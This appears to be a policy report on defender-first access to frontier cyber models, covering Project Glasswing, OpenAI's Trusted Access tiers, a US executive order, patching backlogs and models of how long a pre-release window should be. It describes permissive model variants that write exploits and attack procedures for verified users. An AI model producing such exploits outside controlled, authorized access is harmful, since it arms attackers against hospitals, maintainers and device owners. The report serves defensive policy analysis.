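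In the strictest scheme, only the model's owner, perhaps a government, uses the model. The owner imitates a state attacker against a client's systems and then tells the client what it found. A hospital that couldn't use the model itself would benefit more from this than from an account. But the client has to let the owner into sensitive systems, and if a spy agency runs the service, the client may worry about what the agency will do with the flaws it finds.

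The designers also suggest that developers agree on a common rule, such as giving major software makers 90 days to search their own systems with a new model. They based the 90 days on coordinated disclosure, not on how long repairs take. A developer that delays alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A shared rule would reduce that risk, but it wouldn't bind developers outside the agreement.

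### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's hosted program for Claude Mythos Preview, began in April 2026 with something close to a list of keystone defenders. The twelve launch members were Anthropic itself, four other large technology companies (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

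Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. Usage not covered by credits costs participants $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. A hypothetical thorough scan that read 40 million tokens and wrote 4 million would cost $1,500, so the full credits would cover more than 66,000 such scans. Although $1,500 is a lot for a volunteer, admission and repair work seem to limit the program as a whole more than the price of using the model does.

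On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a second round of about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, adding to roughly 50 initial partners. The new organizations included some in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which were poorly represented in the first group. Many were vendors whose code other organizations rely on. Anthropic chose partners for whom a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

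That test favours scale, and the lone maintainer could pass it even though the rural hospital couldn't. She would still have to meet Anthropic's security requirements to get access. The announcement doesn't list those requirements or describe how Anthropic monitors partners' use of the model.

In the announcement, Anthropic also planned to move its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them, because partners had found flaws faster than anyone could check and patch them. Anthropic promised to give trusted security teams, on request, the tools it had built to help partners search for flaws. For everyone else, it had released Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan code and suggest patches.

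Glasswing has no set date for general access to the model. Anthropic said it was working to make capabilities of this level generally available, but that it lacked strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that had them. In the meantime, it intended to admit more infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety testers. It also planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program to give many more organizations Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks.

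A government can interrupt hosted access too. Anthropic reported that the US government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is a drawback of hosted programs for defenders, who can lose a tool halfway through a scan for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside the hosted model GPT-5.3-Codex, and built the program around checking who a user is. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a maintainer or from a thief who has copied the code. Filters that can't distinguish between them hinder the maintainer. OpenAI committed $10 million in usage credits and set up a separate invitation-only route for teams that needed more permissive models.

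By April OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes automated identity checks for individuals and additional tiers for people willing to prove that they work in cyber defence. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer requests. For example, it would analyse a compiled program for flaws or malicious code without access to the source code.

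In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access for the next generation. In its examples, when asked to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or offered a harmless scanner. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but still declined to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level, wrote a procedure for attacking live targets and tested it on a local server.

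| Level | What changes | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard safeguards | General use |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Fewer refusals for verified defenders | Reviewing code, analysing malware, testing patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Fewest refusals, with stronger checks on users | Authorized test attacks on systems |

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber wasn't meant to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. Its extra training mainly made it refuse fewer requests. The access tiers therefore control which requests the model refuses, so they would achieve little with open weights, where a user can train the refusals away.

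More permissive models come with stricter terms. From 1 June, individual users of the most capable and permissive models had to protect their accounts with a login that resists phishing (tricking someone into handing over a password). Organizations could instead confirm that their own login systems resisted phishing. OpenAI still blocked verified defenders from activities such as stealing passwords, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems.

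OpenAI also warned that it might limit access to permissive models where it can't see how people use them, particularly for customers who come through another company's platform or whose agreement stops OpenAI from storing their requests. A bank may want such an agreement because its requests describe its own weaknesses, and OpenAI may want the records for the same reason. The designers of differential access expected this conflict and noted that a developer could win customers by asking to see less of their use.

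Selected maintainers of critical projects could also get credits and conditional access to OpenAI's code-scanning tool through Codex for Open Source, a program related to Trusted Access. OpenAI had reached more than 1,000 projects by April.

### Narrow or broad admission

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April Anthropic was admitting about 40 organizations and OpenAI thousands of people. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting flaws for wide release. It wanted safeguards that would stop attackers without blocking defenders who make nearly the same requests, and it didn't think anyone had built them.

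OpenAI wrote that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted clear criteria for access that software could increasingly apply. It also believed its existing safeguards were good enough to release its current general models broadly.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the numbers. The companies were describing different models, and OpenAI also restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group at first. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Both companies tied wider access to better safeguards or better checks on users. They mainly disagreed about whether the safeguards of spring 2026 were already good enough.

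An identity check makes a user traceable, but it can't show that she maintains important code or that she won't later misuse an exploit. Choosing organizations by the damage an attack on them could do finds important code more reliably, but it misses unknown researchers who are unusually good at finding flaws. Heron's developer could use both methods, with a short list of organizations that can ship fixes and a larger group of verified researchers working under tighter limits.

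### The US executive order

The US government was already testing some models before launch. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examine unreleased models, as Gold (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. An executive order soon also gave the government a role in choosing who else could use a model before launch.

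President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its second round of partners. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified benchmark to test models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government systems, decides after consulting other officials whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

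The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will also get the model early. The order defines trusted partners only by their purpose, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It also rules out using this section of the order to require a licence to publish or release models.

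Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", so the period is counted back from partner access, not public release. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the same order. News coverage often got this timing wrong. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gives the period as 30 days "before release", which readers could easily take to mean public release.

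Heron's partners get access on 1 March, so under the order's wording the government could have the model 30 days earlier, from 30 January. If the 30 days ran before public release instead, the government would get it on 1 June, four months later and three months after the partners. The order sets no length for the partners' period of early access, so the 122 days are still the developer's choice.

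A rejected draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). To finish by 1 March, a 90-day period would have to start on 1 December 2026, when Heron is still in training. If the government took the full 90 days after training ended on 11 January, the defenders would wait until 11 April and, with the public date fixed, lose 41 of their 122 days.

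The government might use its 30 days to check the model and its own systems before anyone else gets access. But the NSA also collects security flaws for spying. It used an exploit called EternalBlue from at least 2012, and the flaw behind it became public only in 2017. The order allows limits on how the government uses a model, but it doesn't require the government to report every flaw it finds during those 30 days.

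The order also gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to form a voluntary clearinghouse that would check reported flaws and coordinate patches. CISA also had to help critical infrastructure operators get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. A rural hospital that lacks expertise might get help this way, even though it couldn't compete with a browser maker for an early-access place.

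The order doesn't mention or exempt open weights. A model qualifies as a covered frontier model based on its cyber skills, so Heron could be one if its developer volunteered it. The framework that followed may be narrower, since Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* on 5 August that it would exempt lower-cost open models. If that exemption covered a model like Heron, the review would miss a release that its developer can't withdraw, while still covering releases that can be withdrawn.

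The White House finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Outsiders therefore couldn't use it to settle who gets access first and on what terms, and developers of open weights had no public text to plan around.

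The administration's next steps dealt mainly with companies' internal safety. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a voluntary accord that six companies signed on 29 September, agreeing to audits, risk reviews and outside evaluations. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that in December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments might catch a model that behaves dangerously, but they don't cover how a hospital or a maintainer can become a trusted partner.

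### The dispute over exclusion

Early access can favour organizations that are already rich and well connected. The proposal for differential access lists this as a risk, and the first Glasswing list supports the concern. All twelve launch members are headquartered in the United States, and only the Linux Foundation is a nonprofit. The June expansion added organizations in more than 15 countries, though Anthropic didn't give a breakdown. It would bring the program to about 200 partners, at most 0.1% of the hundreds of thousands of defenders that Anthropic expects to need advanced tools.

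Companies left out of early access are at a commercial disadvantage as well as a security one. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection to other companies, and early use of a strong model could improve their products before smaller rivals could respond. A developer may even have to judge an application from one of its own competitors. The differential access proposal suggests that an independent body could run admissions in such cases, and it leaves the antitrust questions to further study.

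Government involvement could make this better or worse. The government could speak for hospitals and utilities that a developer would overlook. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the framework's preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish it. A small developer can't easily follow, or object to, rules that only its larger competitors have read. Foreign defenders also have reason for concern, because an American agency helping to choose partners will probably put American infrastructure first.

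Protecting widely used software also protects people who never get access. Apple has more than 2.35 billion devices in use, and Linux runs on about 63% of servers. If Apple uses Heron to fix its photo code, a shopkeeper in Nairobi gets the same update as a bank in New York. Giving Apple a place will therefore usually protect more people than giving it to any one of Apple's customers.

This reply works better for some partners than others. A flaw that JPMorganChase fixes in its internal systems protects the bank and its customers, but does little for a credit union with different software. The shopkeeper's payment website may contain code that no large company has looked at. The argument is a stronger reason to put makers of shared software first than to admit a company simply because it is large.

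Credits and donations help defenders with the costs that remain once they have access. Anthropic's $4 million for open-source security could be more useful to some maintainers than model credits, because it can pay for the hours spent checking reports and writing patches. But it is a small sum for that work, coming to $4,000 each if spread over a thousand projects. OpenAI's wider tier, with thousands of verified individuals, shows that a developer can admit far more than 200 users to a restricted hosted service.

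Being left out of early access carries a different risk when the weights are due to be released. An organization that Glasswing leaves out doesn't have Mythos Preview, but most of its attackers don't either. If Heron's developer leaves an organization out, it gets the model on 1 July, at the same time as every attacker who wants it, and starts looking for flaws that day. The developer could reduce this problem by admitting defenders in stages, with the makers of shared software in March and many smaller organizations in May. Those admitted in May would have less than two months before the release, which may be enough to install other people's patches and correct bad settings but leaves little time to repair their own old code.

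## From access to installed fixes

Heron's defenders get an account when they are admitted on 1 March, but every phone is still as easy to attack as it was the day before. Even after the defenders find the missing check, each phone stays vulnerable until its owner installs the fix.

SRLabs (2026), a security research company, similarly argued that the number of validated flaws in an earlier Anthropic announcement, more than 500, matters only once maintainers accept the reports, add the fixes to their code and release them, and other products adopt the new version.

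### What a model speeds up

| Step | What a model can do | What waits on people |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search the code | Little, once someone starts the scan |
| Confirm | Build an exploit that demonstrates the flaw | Deciding whether the flaw matters in practice |
| Report | Draft the report | Checking it, and finding time to read it |
| Write the patch | Propose a correction | Completing and approving it |
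| Test | Write and run tests | Deciding that the change is safe to release |
| Ship | Little | Release schedules and other companies' products |
| Install | Little | Administrators and device owners |

Models have sped up the first step, finding flaws, the most. Several Project Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding them more than ten times as fast as before.

Confirming a flaw is quick if the report includes a working exploit. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, calls such a report "basically job done for an engineer" in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Without an exploit, the maintainer has to work out whether a plausible description is true. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* notes that anyone can easily prompt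 a model to find a "problem", but dealing with the resulting report is slow.

By June, many Glasswing partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches. But the Japanese technology site @IT (2026) reported that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file transfer program curl, finds that AI-written patches are often incomplete and need a developer to check and adjust them. Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, requires a person to approve every patch, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

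### The open-source count in May

The most detailed public record of these steps comes from Anthropic, which used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 it had found 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 to be real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical in severity.

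About nine in ten of the assessed flaws were real, but only about six in ten were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic applied the second proportion to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That projection is reasonable if the assessed flaws were typical, but too high if reviewers started with the most convincing ones. Maintainers may also rate flaws as less serious than the outside firms did. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, later compared the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated. He found that Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

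In a separate count of its reports to maintainers, Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 high or critical flaws, including 175 that it had not vetted and only the model had rated. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches:

- Most of the reports were recent, and the usual 90 days hadn't run out.
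- Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for the patch and may miss it.
- Maintainers were already overloaded, and even a slow stream of reports added to their work.

Anthropic also reported that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only flaws that already had a patch, which would make it too optimistic as a forecast. If maintainers have patched two of ten flaws, one after 10 days and the other after 18, the average is 14 days no matter how long the remaining eight take.

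### After the 90 days ran out

The deadlines have passed since May, so later figures can show how much of the shortfall came from counting early. This report uses the 2 November version of Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of its open-source findings. The dashboard covers all severities and includes findings from other Claude models, so its figures shouldn't be compared with the 75 patches out of 530. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the comparable figures for May.

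| Findings of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. By 20 August, all 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were at least 90 days old. Even if all 629 patches counted in November had been for those reports, they would cover only 39% of them. The true share could be higher, because some of the reports were probably duplicates or false alarms and Anthropic still misses some unannounced fixes. But counting early doesn't seem to have been the main reason the first share was low.

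Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reports in May and 71% in November. This drop fits Anthropic's third reason, that maintainers are overloaded, although they had also had less time to answer the newest reports.

Outsiders can't verify most of the patches Anthropic counts on its dashboard. Anthropic also keeps a ledger, a public list of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Garrity found only 217 flaws marked as fixed there, against 629 on the dashboard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Between his September and November analyses, the dashboard gained 208 patches and the ledger gained 15. Anthropic reveals which project a finding belongs to only after its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap. Garrity suspects that nobody is checking the ledger carefully.

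The ledger's 7,349 entries also included 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the dashboard's totals, including the number of reports, fell in November because the company stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Some of the improvement from 6% to 12% may therefore come from the change in counting.

Anthropic's own review was also slow. In September Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to maintainers who ask for them, without human review. Help Net Security reported that testers of an early version accepted 85 of 97 serious findings, rejected one, and found that the other 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings.

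curl's experience was much worse. Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities at all, and he had confirmed six, all of low severity. An earlier Mythos scan in May had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's team accepted one. curl is an unusual case because its developers had already used other AI tools to fix 200 to 300 bugs in the previous eight to ten months, so there was probably less left to find. Still, someone had to read every report.

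With OSS Scanner, maintainers review the findings themselves instead of Anthropic's reviewers. That makes sense for the teams it is meant for, which can already keep up with verified reports and have time for more. It wouldn't help a lone maintainer who is behind on her existing reports. Unreviewed findings also have no mandatory 90-day deadline, which puts less pressure on her but leaves no date by which to expect a patch.

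Funding could pay for some of the hours that maintainers lack. The Atlantic Council (2026) describes $12.5 million in grants from seven technology companies and divisions, announced in March, to help open-source maintainers sort incoming reports and fix the reported flaws. In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software. Credits pay for model use, so they help less with the steps that depend on people. Some of the money is for making projects resistant to whole classes of attack, which could make many individual repairs unnecessary.

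All of this happened under hosted access. On 2 November, nearly seven months after Glasswing began, 4,458 reported findings had no known patch. Heron's window lasts only four months, so its defenders could easily have a similar backlog on 1 July.

### Organizations that fix their own code

Mozilla got through the steps much faster. In April it released Firefox 150, which fixed all 271 flaws Mozilla had found through early hosted access to Mythos Preview, according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, in the Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen, lists 180 of the flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities across Firefox versions in April, compared with a record of 31 the year before.

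The better model was part of the reason. An earlier hosted model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found only 22 flaws in Firefox 148, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. But Mozilla also owns the code, employs people to repair it and decides when to release it, so it didn't have to persuade an outside volunteer to do any of this. Mozilla shipped 271 fixes, but that figure doesn't show how many people had installed them.

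Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic, which relayed these results, did not say how many of the bugs Cloudflare had fixed. Cloudflare has an advantage even over Mozilla because it can protect customers by updating its own servers, without asking them to install anything.

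In Claude Security's first three weeks, business customers used it with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's open-source work with the stronger Mythos Preview had led to 97 known patches by then. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the flaws may differ in severity and many businesses were working at once. The gap is still some evidence that having staff who can change the code may matter more than having the strongest model.

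Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic benefits if its model looks useful. Garrity's employer sells data on vulnerabilities, so he isn't disinterested either. Stenberg's results are valuable partly because he had no product to defend, but they cover only one unusually well-tested program.

### From a shipped patch to a protected device

Some patches have to pass through several organizations before they protect anyone. In 2026 a researcher at the security company Hacktron found a flaw in libheif, real code that other programs use to open images. The flaw, much like Heron's missing check, meant that a specially made picture could cause data to be written past the memory set aside for it. The maintainers fixed it in version 1.23.2, but Hacktron's *Advisories* warns that applications containing their own copy of libheif must update that copy too. The latest version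 of an app can therefore still have the flaw if its maker hasn't adopted the corrected code.

The same problem could be larger for wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw there and built an exploit that could let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. wolfSSL's maintainers have patched the flaw, but each device maker still has to include the patch in an update, and some devices may never get one. On its dashboard, Anthropic counts a flaw like this as patched once the maintainers release the fix, but warns that this doesn't guarantee the fix is widely installed.

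Faster repairs also mean more work for the people who install them. Marinho (2026) reported in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* that Microsoft's August release contained patches for 418 vulnerabilities, 62 of them critical. A hospital can't always install such a release on the day it arrives, because an update that breaks a record system may also harm patients. Anthropic recommends faster testing and installation, as well as measures that don't depend on any particular patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. During a defender window, these measures may be the quickest way for a hospital to protect itself.

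### Gold Eagle

The US government has tried to organize the work between finding a flaw and installing its fix. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 had called for. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

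Steptoe (2026) explains that the clearinghouse is meant to check reported flaws, coordinate scanning, and decide which repairs and patches should come first. It works within VINCE, CISA's existing system for handling vulnerability reports, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Jamison (2026) reported in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that CISA and the Treasury launched software in August to screen and organize submissions.

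A clearinghouse could save maintainers a lot of reading. If three AI companies scan the photo code, the volunteers may receive three differently worded reports of the same missing check. The clearinghouse could combine them into one. It could also tell a hospital which of Microsoft's 418 patches to install first. But the volunteers would still have to write and test the fix, and the hospital would still have to install it.

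When Gold Eagle launched, the White House said the clearinghouse had begun receiving information about vulnerabilities and prioritizing patches, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026). This is evidence that Gold Eagle was operating, but not that any flaws had been fixed. Judging whether it speeds up protection would require knowing how many flaws it had helped to fix, how long that took compared with ordinary reporting, and how many affected systems had installed the patches.

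### Counting protection instead of days

Even a count of installed patches wouldn't show how many attacks they had prevented. The podcast Open Source Security (2026) summarized Garrity's finding that recorded vulnerabilities rose sharply in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers exploited didn't grow year over year. Garrity takes this as a sign of hype. It could also mean that the patches worked, or that few attackers had a comparable model yet. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without a control group of similar software whose maintainers didn't have the model's help.

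A developer could create a rough control group with little extra work. No program can scan every project at once, so the developer could scan projects of similar importance in random order, then compare attacks on those scanned early with attacks on those scanned late. Because so few flaws are exploited in any year, the comparison might need thousands of projects to detect a difference. It would also work better for hosted programs, which can keep running, than for a short window before an open release.

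Installed protection is easier to measure. Suppose Heron's developer announces on 1 June that sixty defenders have had access for 92 days and found 3,000 serious flaws. Those figures are little help in judging how well protected devices will be in July. Suppose the developer also reports that maintainers have patched 900 of the flaws, that 500 of those patches have reached finished products, and that for 200 flaws at least four in five affected devices are running the fix. If the weights came out that day, each of the other 2,800 flaws would still be open on more than one in five affected devices.

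Collecting these figures would take planning, because a phone maker can usually see which version its phones are running, but the volunteers who maintain the photo code can't. The developer could require companies to report installation figures as a condition of early access, and ask outside testers to sample systems that nobody monitors. It should also weight the results by how serious each flaw is and how many people it exposes, so that hundreds of trivial fixes don't hide one unfixed flaw that affects every phone. Commey's model uses a single representative deployment and leaves out fixes that don't work and uneven installation, both of which a real release decision would have to include.

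## How long the window would need to be

Heron's developer allows 122 days between the start of defenders' access and the release of the weights, but nothing in the example shows that this is long enough. The other figures don't establish how long the window needs to be either. The 30 days in the US executive order are for government review, and the 90 days suggested for large software makers come from coordinated disclosure.

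Two papers from 2026 try to calculate how long the window should be. In Landolt and colleagues' paper, the developer weighs the protection the window provides against the drawbacks of waiting. Commey also accounts for an attacker who may get an equivalent model elsewhere during the window, which limits what any window can achieve.

### A race in weekly rounds

In Landolt and colleagues' game, the developer announces a window, then a defender and an attacker compete over one or more flaws. The defender has the new model from the start, while the attacker uses the previous generation until the window closes and then gets the new one too.

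Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install over the following weeks. Attackers have to find the flaw, which is quicker if they can study a shipped patch, and write an exploit. They can then attack every week.

Each round lasts seven days. A player tries one step on one flaw per round and, if the attempt fails, has to try again the next week. The chance of success depends on the player's model. The paper estimates that a player with Mythos Preview has a 0.31 chance per week of finding the flaw, so finding it takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. The table uses the paper's estimates to add up the time each side needs for all its steps on a single flaw, leaving out the attacker's shortcut.

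| Model that both sides use | Average weeks until the defender ships a patch | Average weeks until the attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| o4-mini | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker's exploit is ready about three weeks before the patch ships. The window is meant to reverse that order. If the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the exploit takes 11.7 weeks to build, and the patch ships about a week and a half before the exploit is ready.

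Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead to the defender having more steps to complete. But by their estimates, the attacker is ahead only from Opus 4.5 onwards. With the two older models, the patch ships first, although users still need weeks to install it.

The installation rate is based on 63 days, the software industry's average time to fix a known flaw. That is nine weekly rounds, so one ninth of devices (a rate of about 0.11) install the patch each week until all of them have it. This is probably too optimistic, because the average device would then wait only about half of the 63 days.

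When both sides have the same model, improving it hardly helps the defender. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's score rose only from −13.79 to −13.22 (zero would mean no losses), while the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. Better models speed up both sides but don't make users install patches faster, so the attacker is ready earlier and has more weeks to attack unpatched devices.

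Skill at writing and testing patches affected the defender's losses most. If every device could install updates in about two weeks instead of nine, attackers in the game would stop studying patches, because too few devices would still be unpatched by the time the exploit was ready.

### 24 weeks for two flaws, 12 for one

To find the best window, Landolt and colleagues check every length from 0 to 48 weeks. For each length, they work backwards from the last week to find both players' best moves, and add up the damage. They then give the developer a penalty of 0.05 units for each week of delay, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched.

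For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window was 12 weeks when there was one flaw and 24 weeks when there were two. The 24-week window cut the defender's losses by 3.48 units compared with immediate release. Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 throughout cut them by 3.75, so the 24-week window gave the defender more than nine tenths of the possible benefit.

They also tested whether the answer depended on the exact skill estimates. They redrew the estimates 150 times for each of four model upgrades and re-solved the one-flaw game each time.

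| Upgrade | Draws in which a window was best | Median window | Range, leaving out the top and bottom tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 25 weeks | 8 to 36 weeks |
| o4-mini to Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 weeks | 9 to 25 weeks |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 weeks | 2 to 15 weeks |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 weeks | 9 to 15 weeks |

A window was best in 80% to 95% of draws. But the draws varied only the players' skills, so these percentages aren't the probability that a real window would help.

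The skill estimates are shaky. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, converted benchmark results into weekly success rates. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the spread between their estimates probably understates the real uncertainty.

Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and assumed one at which the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. A higher cost shortens the window in steps and a lower one lengthens it, so the 168 days depend partly on that choice. The game also assumes that the developer cares about all of the defender's losses. The paper acknowledges that a company that bears only some of them would release the weights sooner.

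The best window depends heavily on workload. Adding a second flaw doubles it from 12 weeks to 24, because each player gets one action a week however many flaws there are. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws, but they had many teams working at once. A realistic window would depend on the number of flaws per team, and a game limited to three flaws and one defender is little help in estimating it.

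The game's results for long windows depend most on the assumption that the attacker gets nothing better than the old model until the window closes. A rival lab could publish a model equivalent to the new one in week 5, but the game doesn't include that possibility.

### Adding an attacker with other options

For the window to be useful, defenders must deploy protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. Commey treats the times at which defenders deploy protection and attackers obtain a substitute as random, and asks how likely this condition is to hold.

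Let $\mu$ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection and $\lambda$ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, both per year. A rate of 2.5 a year means an average wait of 1/2.5 years, or 146 days. Commey also assumes that the daily chance of finishing stays constant until the work is done.

The chance that defenders finish in a short interval $dt$ at time $t$ is $\mu e^{-\mu t}\,dt$. The chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over a window of $\tau$ years gives

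$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \int_0^{\tau} \mu e^{-\mu t}e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

The fraction is the chance that defenders would win the race if the developer never released the weights. The bracket is the chance that at least one side has finished by the end of the window. As the window grows, the bracket approaches 1, so the probability of success approaches a ceiling of $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$.

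The table uses $\mu = 2.5$. In the middle column, $\lambda$ is 0.95, so attackers need a little over a year on average. In the last column, $\lambda$ is 3, so they need four months on average. The 2.5 and 0.95 are Commey's illustrative values, not measurements, and the 3 is included to show a faster attacker.

| Window | Success with slower attackers ($\lambda = 0.95$) | Success with faster attackers ($\lambda = 3$) |
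|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 9% |
| 30 days | 18% | 17% |
| 90 days | 42% | 34% |
| 122 days (Heron) | 50% | 38% |
| 168 days | 58% | 42% |
| 365 days | 70% | 45% |
| No release | 72% | 45% |

These probabilities are for one representative protection. If Heron's defenders were working on many similar flaws, the expected share fixed in time would also be 38%. Patching the other 62% would still be useful, because a patch that arrives after the substitute still stops later attacks.

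The attacker's speed hardly matters for the shortest windows, because after 30 days few attackers have found a substitute and few defenders have finished. With long windows, the result depends almost entirely on the attacker's speed. Against the faster attackers, extending the window from 168 days to a year adds only three percentage points.

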